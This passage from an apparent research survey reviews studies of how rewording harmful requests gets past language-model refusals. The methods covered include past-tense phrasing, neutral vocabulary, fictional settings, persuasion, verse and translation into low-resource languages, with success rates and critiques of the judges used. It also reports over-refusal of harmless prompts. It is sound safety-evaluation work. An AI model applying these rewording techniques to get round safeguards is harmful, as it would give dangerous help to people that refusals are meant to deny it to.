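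Park and colleagues argue that models recognise the harm in past-tense requests but then fail to start refusing. They found internal components that distinguish past from present tense, and switching these off lowered the harmful-answer rate by 4 to 13 percentage points. This links tense to the failure to refuse, but the claim that the models had recognised the harm rests on other research. The harmful-answer rates also vary considerably between studies. Before any components were switched off, Gemma-2-9B had a rate of 38%, compared with 74% in the original study, on the same requests with the same number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, and their standing instructions may also have differed.

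### Whether a question about the past is the same request

Someone writing a history of burglary may well want to know how people picked locks in the 1920s, and it is fine for a model to answer. If rewording harmful requests in the past tense makes them legitimate, models should refuse them less often, and the experiment measures good judgement as much as bad.

The study has a partial defence, because the judge compared each reply with the original request. A model could therefore answer the historical question in general terms without being marked harmful. The rewordings also weren't always very historical. One of the three worked examples asks about the 2020s, and instructions that worked then would presumably work now. But the defence depends on the judge being strict about what counts as harmful, and the generic o1 replies it marked as harmful suggest that it sometimes wasn't.

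Putting a request in the past tense can produce a reasonable history question or a thinly disguised harmful request, depending on the subject. OpenAI (2025) published an example of each from an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. When asked how people had promoted racism in the past, Claude Opus 4 listed segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience, and explained why it is useful to recognise them. OpenAI presents this reply as a failure, though most of it could appear in a school textbook. OpenAI's o4-mini explained how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors, with enough practical detail on forging records to help a dishonest owner today.

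This also makes the differences that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found between kinds of harm harder to interpret. For most models, past-tense questions succeeded almost every time on hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more conspicuous words, which often trigger a refusal even after rewording. If they are right, this is evidence that models react to vocabulary, but they didn't vary the vocabulary to check.

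Another explanation is that these categories contain more requests for a particular piece of writing. A method of picking locks is the same whether one asks about the past or the present, but a question about how people used to write abusive messages calls for a description rather than a message. A strict judge would mark that description as failing to fulfil the original request, so the harmful-answer rate would be low even without any refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly noticed that the attack worked less well on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a certain event. Ten requests per category are too few to show how much each explanation contributes.

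### Retests on newer models

The joint exercise, whose results OpenAI published in August 2025, also retested the past-tense rewording. OpenAI applied about 20 modifications, including the past tense, to each of 60 questions based on StrongREJECT. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the modifications but were most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were vulnerable to it much more consistently. The ranking of the companies' models is uncertain because OpenAI gives no separate percentage for tense and its staff found many mistakes by the automatic grader, more of them in the results for the two Claude models. The finding that GPT-4o was still vulnerable a year after the original study is better supported, because the older OpenAI models were still clearly weak overall after staff had reviewed the errors by hand.

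Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in West Africa, put each into four time frames in both English and Hausa, and collected one reply per version from each model. Of the 360 replies in each time frame, 60% were harmful when the request was in the present tense, 84% in the past and 43% in the future. All three models gave harmful replies most often in the past tense and least often in the future. In English, 62% of GPT-5.1's replies were safe in the present tense, compared with 17% in the past.

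These rates aren't comparable with the 1% and 88% for GPT-4o. A baseline of 60% means that the models answered most of the undisguised requests, probably because the set includes milder topics such as cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters. But since the models replied only once to each version, repeated attempts can't explain the difference between tenses.

The future-tense result is more surprising. Future-tense questions produced fewer harmful answers than the original wording here, but many more in the 2024 study. The different baselines may explain this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion started from commands, whereas Said and Sani illustrate their present-tense version with a question beginning "How to". If much of the earlier rise came from turning commands into questions, changing the tense of a question would not reproduce it. The future versions also ask for predictions,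 for example about how students will cheat ten years from now, and a vague forecast is easier to judge safe than a working method. Said and Sani say the models refused future questions out of caution, but a count of safe replies doesn't show how many were refusals.

The 2024 percentages no longer describe the models most people use, though the effect was still present in three leading models at the end of 2025. None of these retests covers a model released in 2026 or repeats the 20-attempt procedure on a leading commercial model. The effect may have shrunk since then, given that *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports small and mostly insignificant average effects for other rewordings on more recent systems.

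### Academic, professional and hypothetical framing

Changing the tense can make a request sound less like a plan. Users can also present the request as teaching material, claim a professional reason or ask in the abstract. Recent experiments with such framings have found large effects in both directions.

*DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models to write misleading arguments, such as personal attacks in place of a reply to the point, reports the biggest drop. Refusals by the Claude and GPT models in the test fell sharply when the prompt presented the task as coaching. The effect size (h) was above 1.1, roughly equivalent to a fall from 50% to 5%. The subject of the argument made almost no difference. In about 89% to 99% of the coaching replies, depending on the model, the fallacies were labelled as fallacies. A labelled example is more useful to a student than to a propagandist, so the models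 were to some extent responding to a different request rather than failing to recognize the same one. The framings also differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute the drop to the word "coach" or any other single feature.

*SciIntBench* (2026) found a steadier pattern in requests for help with research misconduct, where models refused less often as the prompts became more covert. This result is equally consistent with models reacting to incriminating words and with models reacting to evidence of dishonesty, since covert prompts contain less of both.

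A respectable framing can also make refusals more common. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) compares small models' replies to the same prompts with and without an opening that invokes legal authority. Among the prompts on which a model's decision changed, more moved towards refusal than away from it, for Llama, Apertus and Gemma models in all three languages tested. Claiming authority is a familiar way of trying to get a model to comply, and the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign. If so, they were reacting to wording here too, but by refusing more often rather than less.

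Other models refuse at the same rate under every framing, but this doesn't always show that they recognise danger. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline or dual-use prompt under every framing. A rate of 100% can't rise any further, and a model that refuses everything on a topic may be recognising danger or just the topic. Amazon's Nova Pro refused none of the prompts under three framings and 87% under a fourth that included an explicit safety instruction, so its refusals depended far more on that instruction than on how the request was worded.

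*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) comes closest to a single-factor experiment. It tests four features of a request, including the user's stated goal and motive. For each feature, one model rewrote 50 prompts to change only that feature, and a second model checked the rewrites. Only 116 of the 200 passed, including just 13 of the 50 for the stated goal, which suggests that rewording often changes more than one thing. The largest difference in refusals appeared when a request to do something became a question about whether doing it would be acceptable. Of the four changes, this one also most clearly alters what the user is asking for, because a model can explain why it is wrong to invent data without inventing any.

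## Experiments that soften or remove explicit words

Putting a request in the past tense usually doesn't change its vocabulary, so "How did people pick locks?" still mentions picking locks. Golchin and Wetter instead replaced alarming words with neutral ones and real settings with invented ones, while trying to keep the aim of each request the same. Ten models that had refused nearly all the original requests gave harmful answers to most of the reworded ones.

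### The ten-model experiment

In the original wording, the ten models' average harmful-answer rate was 3.86% on AdvBench (the 207 requests left after the removal of near-duplicates), 10.55% on HarmBench and 3.54% on StrongREJECT. After rewording, the averages rose to 87.54%, 79.10% and 88.06%, respectively. Golchin and Wetter had developed their method on the first two sets, so the StrongREJECT result checks that it works on other requests. StrongREJECT's low starting rate partly reflects the selection of prompts that models already refused, but this does not affect the rate after rewording.

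An earlier version of the paper, with seven models and no StrongREJECT, gives these harmful-answer rates.

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
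| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 91.8% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 89.4% | 5.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% | 92.3% | 21.5% | 81.0% |

After rewording, the rates range from about 80% to 92% on AdvBench and from 71% to 89% on HarmBench. If these seven results carried over unchanged to the later version, the three added models averaged 0.3% on AdvBench and 3% on HarmBench with the original wording, and 89% and 77% after rewording. That would mean they refused the original requests more reliably than the first seven models but did no better overall on the reworded ones.

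With 200 requests, chance could move a rate of 80% by five or six points either way, so most of the differences between models after rewording mean little. GPT-4o's change in rank on HarmBench is too large to dismiss as chance. It had the lowest harmful-answer rate of the seven models in the original wording and the highest after rewording, so its original score was a poor guide to how it would respond to the reworded requests.

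The figures above come from one rewording of each request, so repeated attempts don't explain the rise. In the past-tense experiment, they explained part of it. When Golchin and Wetter revised the requests that had failed and tried again, the rates reached 90% to 100%, but the first rewording accounted for most of the increase.

The researchers also turned reasoning down or off where they could, so the results may not hold for the same models when they reason at length. Most of these models are no longer current, and Golchin and Wetter say they have worked with the affected companies to improve their products.

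### How GPT-5.1 scored the replies

Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rate each reply to a reworded request on two separate five-level scales, one for how unsafe the reply was and one for how far its details would work in the real world. They counted a reply as harmful only if it scored in the top three levels of both, because a reply about an invented world could be alarming to read but useless outside it.

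The second test removed very few replies. In the seven-model version, an average of 87.6% of replies to the reworded AdvBench requests were unsafe, and 86.8% were both unsafe and usable. For HarmBench the figures were 81.5% and 79.8%. Nearly all the unsafe replies may have been useful to a criminal, but the test was also easy to pass. A reply could pass even if it needed "noticeable interpretation or restructuring" and wasn't immediately operational. GPT-5.1 also had instructions to consider every way someone might adapt a reply to real life. A stricter standard, closer to what an attacker could use straight away, would probably have given a lower rate.

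GPT-5.1 scored replies to the original and reworded requests under different instructions. For the original requests, it received only the reply and used a safety scale but no usability scale. For the reworded requests, it also received a short statement of the original aim. These differences weaken the comparison, though the low rates for the original requests are probably about right, because a plain refusal is safe under either set of instructions. GPT-4o, for example, produced no harmful replies to the original AdvBench requests. The greater risk is that the looser reading of fictional material pushed up the rates for reworded requests. Scoring both groups of replies under both sets of instructions would have measured any such effect.

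GPT-5.1 both wrote the reworded requests and judged the replies. It didn't see the reworded requests when judging, so it couldn't simply approve its own rewordings. But it might have made the same mistake twice, first wrongly judging that a rewording kept the original aim and then that the reply served it.

The paper's appendix reports a check in which three experts rated 100 randomly chosen replies. GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of the experts on safety for 90% of the replies and on usability for 94%. Pairs of experts agreed less often, 82% of the time on safety and 77% on usability. So GPT-5.1 seems to have applied the scales about as consistently as a person would, although this doesn't show that the scales' thresholds are right.

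High agreement is also easier to reach when most replies get the same label. If 90 of the 100 replies were harmful, a judge that labeled every reply harmful would agree with the experts 90% of the time. Golchin and Wetter give this imbalance as their reason for not reporting the usual statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Still, even if every disagreement about safety came from GPT-5.1 labeling a harmless reply harmful, the harmful-answer rate would fall by only about ten percentage points, and most of the rise would remain.

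The experts rated the replies rather than the reworded requests. They were instructed to judge each reply against the aim of the original request, which was the only safeguard if a rewording lost that aim.

### Two changes at once

Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words, more than malicious intent, drive the models' refusals. Their experiment can't establish this, because it changed the setting of the requests as well as the wording. Separating the two effects takes four versions of each request:

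| | Real setting | Invented setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming words** | r₀₀ | r₀₁ |
| **Neutral words** | r₁₀ | r₁₁ |

Each r is a harmful-answer rate. The total rise is then

r₁₁ − r₀₀ = (r₁₀ − r₀₀) + (r₀₁ − r₀₀) + I

where the first term is the effect of neutral words alone, the second is the effect of an invented setting alone, and I is whatever the combination adds or takes away. The experiment measured only r₀₀ and r₁₁. On HarmBench the difference was about 69 points, which could have come mostly from the words, mostly from the setting, or from the two together. The paper reports no test of either change by itself.

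Golchin and Wetter also count some real-world references as triggering cues, so they could reply that moving a harmful request to an invented world removes one more cue. On their account, naming an actual group or institution in the request can set off a refusal just as "steal" can. But this stretches the idea of a cue a long way. A model may answer a question about an invented world because it treats the consequences as invented too. That would be quite a dangerous misjudgement about what the user plans to do with the answer, rather than a reaction to vocabulary.

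There is good evidence that a high refusal rate on AdvBench or HarmBench doesn't predict that a model will refuse requests disguised in this way. Other evidence is needed to show how much of the fall in refusals comes from the words alone. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing a single alarming word lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, but they tested harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused.

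### SORRY-Bench and the effect of single changes

In an older experiment, *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and phrased them all as commands. They then made 20 altered copies of the whole set, each with only one kind of change. Eleven copies are in ordinary English, of which six change the style of the requests and five add some form of persuasion. The other nine use codes or foreign languages.

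The researchers tested eight models on the altered copies and judged the answers with a small model they had trained on human labels. Any substantial help counted as a harmful answer, and the categories included milder topics such as legal advice, so the rates of harmful answers to the original wording were already between 16% and 68%. The table gives the change from those rates in percentage points.

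| Change to the request | Average of eight models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Question instead of command | −4 | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | +1 | −11 to +12 |
| Misspellings | +3 | −2 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialects | +5 | −4 to +14 |
| Role play | +11 | −4 to +30 |
| Technical terms | +14 | +8 to +19 |
| Evidence-based persuasion | +27 | 0 to +52 |
| Expert endorsement | +38 | +16 to +61 |
| Logical appeal | +40 | +11 to +67 |
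| Authority endorsement | +42 | +20 to +61 |
| Misrepresentation | +45 | +22 to +66 |

Of the six style changes, only technical terms raised the harmful-answer rate for every model. This change is also the closest to swapping alarming everyday words for neutral ones, but its effect was far smaller than the 69 to 85 points that Golchin and Wetter found. The comparison is rough because the models, requests and judges all differ, but it suggests that neutral wording was only part of the reason for their result.

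The effect of slang varied by model. Slang raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 points for GPT-4o and lowered it by 11 for a small Mistral model. A weak model may misunderstand slang and so give fewer harmful answers without refusing more often. Misspellings made little difference to most models, though they raised the rate for Google's Gemma by 12 points.

The past-tense experiments changed the tense and turned commands into questions at the same time. Xie and colleagues found that the question form alone added only 2 points for GPT-4o, so the more important change may have been asking what other people did or will do, instead of asking for help oneself.

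Role play is the closest of these changes to an invented setting. It raised the rate by 19 to 30 points for three of the models (Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat) but changed it by only −4 to +8 points for the other five. So a fictional frame alone was not enough to defeat most of the models in 2024. It might still work when combined with neutral wording, the combination Golchin and Wetter used.

Persuasion had a much larger effect than any change in style. But it adds a reason to comply, so its effect isn't good evidence that models react to alarming words. The added reasons may also affect the replies. Xie and colleagues noticed that after persuasion, some models produced lists that looked like harmful help but didn't meet the request. They included such replies in the judge's training data so that it would be less likely to mistake them for harmful help.

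### Results from 2026

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20 changes on 17 systems, including recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table gives the harmful-answer rates for six of them.

| Model | Original wording | Average of six styles | Average of five kinds of persuasion | Highest of all 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
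| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 26.1% (slang) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 45.1% | 57.6% (logical appeal) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 47.9% | 58.5% (logical appeal) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% | 82.8% | 91.5% (misrepresentation) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 34.2% | 88.4% | 94.3% (misrepresentation) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 39.0% | 88.0% | 94.4% (misrepresentation) |

Changing the style made almost no difference on average for the three commercial models. Slang was the most effective change for GPT-5.5, so technical terms can have added at most 9 points, compared with 19 for GPT-4o two years earlier. Persuasion also had no effect on GPT-5.5 on average, but it more than doubled the rates for the two Claude models.

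For about a fifth of the requests in their original wording, either GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply or the provider's filter blocked the exchange. Latif and colleagues scored these cases as safe. If the same happened with the altered requests, part of GPT-5.5's apparent steadiness comes from the filter or from empty replies. The rates for all the models also depend heavily on the judge. Under a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8's harmful-answer rate in the original wording was 5.5% instead of 23.2%, so its 58.5% rate for logical appeal might also be much lower.

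The same experiment bears on whether Golchin and Wetter would have found safer behaviour if they had left reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B, an open model that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on raised the rate of harmful answers to requests in their original wording from 37.1% to 58.6%. Reasoning therefore can't be assumed to make a model safer, though results from one family of small models are weak evidence of how the commercial models would behave.

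In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) found a moderate overall effect in another open model, Qwen3.5-27B. It gave harmful answers to 17.1% of the SORRY-Bench requests in their original wording and to an average of 25.4% across 19 altered versions. Persuasion was again the most effective change. The average includes coded requests, which many models fail to understand, so it probably understates the effect of changes made within English.

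They then trained the model on about 7,000 examples of supportive refusals, and its rate fell to zero on both the original requests and all 19 altered versions. But the trained model did worse on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous and harmful questions built on similar sentences. It refused only 17% of the harmful ones, down from 59% before training. Barmina and colleagues suggest that it treated these questions as outside the areas it had trained on. It may instead have learned to recognise the kind of request that safety benchmarks contain, since its training prompts came from 16 of them.

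Some changes of style have large effects. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti and colleagues (2025) tested harmful requests in verse on 25 models. They reported average success rates of 62% for poems written by people and about 43% for requests that a model converted into verse.

The SORRY-Bench styles are also a limited test of softer language, because a request in slang or technical terms can still state its aim outright. Rewording can have a much larger effect when the aim is only implied. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that Gemma-4-31B-IT complied at least once in eight attempts with 52.6% of 647 requests when they were worded most indirectly, but with only 1.9% when they were worded most bluntly.

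### What this implies about developers' private tests

Golchin and Wetter also argue, for two reasons, that developers' private safety tests and the accompanying training probably rely too much on alarming language. First, they developed their method using only public prompt sets, yet it succeeded against every model they tried. Second, developers had described these models as reasonably safe based on their own tests, as the public sets also suggest.

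We can't infer much about the wording of the private tests from either reason. A developer could test thousands of plainly worded requests and still miss those set in invented worlds. It could also know about the weakness and release the model anyway, perhaps because the available fixes made the model refuse too many harmless requests. A general judgment that a model is reasonably safe may rest on many kinds of test, so its agreement with an AdvBench score doesn't show that those tests are worded like AdvBench.

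The 2026 results also suggest that developers differ. If filters and empty replies don't account for GPT-5.5's resistance to persuasion, OpenAI has probably prepared its models for more than blunt requests. Anthropic's models were much more vulnerable to persuasion, although changes in style hardly affected them.

The argument about training is stronger. A model's answers come directly from its training, so if it answers 80% or 90% of reworded requests, that shows its training didn't prepare it for them, whatever its developer tested in private. Outsiders would need to see the private tests' prompts, or have the developers run reworded versions of them, to find out whether those tests share the weakness.

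## Experiments with fixed rewordings and translations

In the experiments on tense and softened wording, the researchers tried new versions of a request over several attempts, so different models could receive different texts. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes models hard to compare, since one may have received a more effective version than another. Writing every version in advance and sending identical texts to all the models avoids this problem.

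*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* applied this method to 370 requests and five models, and found that rewording hardly changed the average rate of harmful answers. But depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe reply in their original wording and a harmful answer in another version.

### How the researchers prepared the versions

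Some studies have the tested model do the rewording itself, for example by telling it to translate a request and then answer it. A model that translates badly would then look safe. Using a different language model for the rewording causes another problem, because models with safety training tend to refuse to reword harmful requests or to distort them.

The researchers therefore made three of the four new versions with tools that never refuse. The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, with duplicates removed. The lock examples in the table are invented. The last column gives the share of new versions that the judge rated as keeping the original aim.

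| Version | How the researchers made it | Example | Same aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Taken from the prompt set | How do I pick a lock? | – |
| Paraphrase | Machine translation into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back | How can I open a lock with a pick? | 92% |
| Chinese | Machine translation | 如何撬锁？ | 94% |
| Mixed | A program put noun phrases into Chinese and left the rest in English | How do I pick 一把锁? | 94% |
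| Indirect question | DeepSeek-V3, a language model, with instructions that discouraged refusal | What would someone need to know to pick a lock? | 82% |

All the models had the same system prompt, ran at a temperature of zero (the setting that varies replies least), and could write at most 256 tokens per reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was chosen to judge every reply because none of the tested models came from Anthropic. A person also labelled 185 of the replies without seeing Claude's labels, and the two agreed closely about which were harmful in English, Chinese and mixed text.

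### Small changes in the average

The table gives the harmful-answer rate for each version.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

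Averaged over the five models, the rate was 12.4% for the original wording, 12.5% for Chinese, and between 8% and 11% for the other versions. If inflation is defined by harmful answers, these models' scores were hardly inflated, whereas Golchin and Wetter found large rises with rewordings written by a model.

The researchers compared each new version with the original for each model, making 20 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of tests, six differences were statistically significant, and five of those were reductions in harmful answers. The sixth was an increase for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests went from a safe reply to a harmful one and two went the other way.

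Rewording may still have had an effect in the other 14 comparisons. The test uses only the requests whose outcome changed, and in half of the comparisons there were 26 or fewer. With 26, it could reliably detect a split of about 20 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, a net change of roughly four percentage points across the 370 requests, but it would often miss a smaller difference.

Some of the reductions are also less reassuring than they look. DeepSeek-V3 gave far fewer harmful answers to indirect questions, but it had written those questions itself, and nearly a fifth of them had lost the original aim. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer harmful answers in Chinese even though it refused less often, so the improvement didn't come from extra refusals.

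### Requests that fail in at least one version

An average treats a request that becomes dangerous and another that becomes safe as cancelling out. To count the failures separately, the researchers calculated the share of requests that got a harmful answer in any of the five versions, which they call the union:

union rate = (1/N) · Σ max(hᵢ₁, hᵢ₂, hᵢ₃, hᵢ₄, hᵢ₅)

where hᵢⱼ is 1 if version j of request i got a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

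Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 55 of the 370 requests (14.9%) in their original wording, and no other version produced more. But another 48 requests got a harmful answer in at least one of the new versions, bringing the total to 103 (27.8%). Only 29 requests got a harmful answer in Chinese, so at least 26 of the original 55 must have got a safe answer in that version.

| Model | Harmful in original wording | Harmful in worst single version | Harmful in at least one version | Safe in original, harmful in another | Harmless prompts newly refused |
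|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

A union can only rise as versions are added, so the higher figure could have come from repeated attempts rather than from rewording. To check this, the researchers sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 and found no new failures among the 370 requests. DeepSeek-V3 worded its reply differently in 98% of the repeats, but the judge's label never changed.

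This is good evidence that the wording caused the new failures in those two models. The researchers didn't repeat the check with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. They also kept the temperature at zero. Chatbots in ordinary use usually give more varied replies, so repeating a request could matter more there.

Judging errors could also raise the union. If a judge wrongly labelled 1% of safe replies as harmful, and the errors were independent, judging five replies instead of one would add about four percentage points. The labels were stable when the same prompt was repeated, which makes this less likely, although five replies to one prompt are probably more alike than replies to five different prompts.

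Versions that lost the original aim explain little of the result. When the researchers excluded them, the share of requests that failed in at least one version fell only from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The failures also overlapped considerably. If they had been independent, the rates in the first table would imply a share of about 42% for that model. On average, testing one randomly chosen version found 53% of the requests that failed in any version, and testing three found 85%.

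Those percentages apply only to these five versions, which aren't a representative sample of how people write. Three of the four new versions depend on the same translation service. The models are no longer current, and the 256-token limit may have cut off some replies before they became harmful.

The relevant figure depends on whether the user tries again after a refusal. The original score was about right, or slightly understated safety, for someone who asks once in whatever words come to mind. But it overstated the safety of all five models for someone who rewords a refused request.

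### The same test with harmless prompts

The researchers then reworded 250 harmless prompts from XSTest in the same ways. Depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of them got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one new version. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this share was larger than the share of harmful requests whose responses became unsafe after rewording.

Rewording therefore seems to have moved borderline decisions in both directions, rather than simply weakening the models' defences. One would expect this if a model scores each prompt against a threshold and the score varies slightly between versions. Prompts from XSTest, which sound dangerous, are probably near the threshold more often than everyday questions. The harmless and harmful prompts also cover different topics, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared precisely.

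A model that recognised harm perfectly would have made the same decision on every version of a request. But the experiment is a weak test of whether alarming words cause refusals, because most versions kept those words or translated them directly, and a Chinese word for "steal" is still an alarming word for a model trained on Chinese.

### Translation in 2023

Translation had a much larger effect on earlier models. In October 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4 could be made to help with many AdvBench requests by translating them with Google Translate. They translated all 520 requests into 12 languages, translated the replies back into English, and had people sort them into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies. The unclear replies included nonsense, misreadings, and replies that only translated the request or named its language.

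The table gives some of their results. The final column shows harmful answers as a share of all replies, excluding the unclear ones.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% | 7% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
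| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |

The last four are low-resource languages, meaning that little text in them is available for training models. The paper is best known for a success rate of 79%, where a request counts as successful if it worked in any of these four languages. The highest rate for a single language was 53%.

GPT-4 refused hardly any of the Hmong requests, but most of its replies to them were unclear, so counting only harmful answers makes Hmong look safer than Scots Gaelic. Yong and colleagues describe one case in which GPT-4 misread a request for a computer script as being about the script of a play.

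At about the same time, Deng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in an early multilingual study. According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), they found that models gave unsafe replies about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Their study introduced MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, which later researchers have used to check whether the problem remains.

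### Translation on newer models

For leading commercial models, most of the safety gap between low-resource and high-resource languages has closed. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models, most of them from 2025 or later. On average, 24.5% of replies were unsafe in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages, and Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 percentage points less safe. The gap was much wider for Mistral Large 3, at 8.8 points, and for the small, older Llama 3.1-8B, at 17.4.

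*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared safety scores in English with scores across four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got a perfect 1.00 on both, so the test was too easy to reveal any difference between languages for them. Most of the other 12 models did slightly worse across the four languages, with an average drop of 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. The 0.53 includes English, so the model's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49.

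Small open models are still much less safe in some languages than in others. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three of these models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages, including Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 HarmBench requests in English, but gave 35 (9.3%) to 375 translated requests. With only 75 English requests, its true rate of unsafe replies in English could be as high as about 4%.

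The direction of the effect also varies between models. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) adapted 200 HarmBench requests to 60 languages and tested eight open models. Besides translating the requests, they varied the harmful terms and paraphrased the sentences around them. The harmful-answer rate for Olmo 3.1 32B rose from 0% on the original English requests to an average of 13.7% on the adapted ones, but for Llama 3.3 70B it fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% on both. The researchers also made a version that replaced some terms with local groups, places or events, and most models gave fewer harmful answers to it than to the version without these replacements.

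GPT-OSS-20B also gave almost no harmful answers in any language, but it refused 32% of the harmless counterparts that Neuwinger and colleagues built from the same sentences, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Native or fluent speakers judged these prompts harmless in only 65% of their ratings, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

Lee and colleagues found a similar split between English and Korean. They measured how often 14 models complied with 1,235 short, direct requests about threats to security and public safety. On average, the closed commercial models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while the open models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often. Averaged over all 14 models, the difference was less than one point. Part of the commercial models' caution was indiscriminate, since in the main test, which used more elaborate prompts,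 models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often.

The safety gap between English and other languages remains even with careful translation, at least for older models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes in which native speakers checked translations into nine languages and reviewed the replies of Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Safety in the other languages was generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percent. The exception was privacy, where English did worse than several other languages.

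The exercise also showed that the judge can affect comparisons between languages. An automatic judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, most often because it accepted replies that opened with a warning and then helped. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests less often in ten African languages than in English translation, but the size of the gap depended on the program used to detect refusals. One program found more refusals in the African languages than another did, possibly because it could read longer texts without cutting them off.

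### Weaker safety training or failure to understand

A low refusal rate in Yoruba could mean that the model's safety training doesn't carry over to Yoruba, or that the model doesn't know what the request says. Suppose that a model understands a share u of the harmful requests in a language and refuses a share r of those it understands. If it replies to the remainder with something irrelevant,

refusal rate = u · r

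harmful-answer rate = u · (1 − r)

A model can become more dangerous in a language just by getting better at it. Suppose a model understands every harmful request in English and refuses 95% of them, so it gives harmful answers to 5%. In another language, it understands only 10% of the requests and refuses half of those. Its harmful-answer rate is again 5%, although it is ten times as likely to help with a request it understands. If it later understands 90% of the requests in that language and, with the same safety training, still refuses half of those, its harmful-answer rate rises to 45%.

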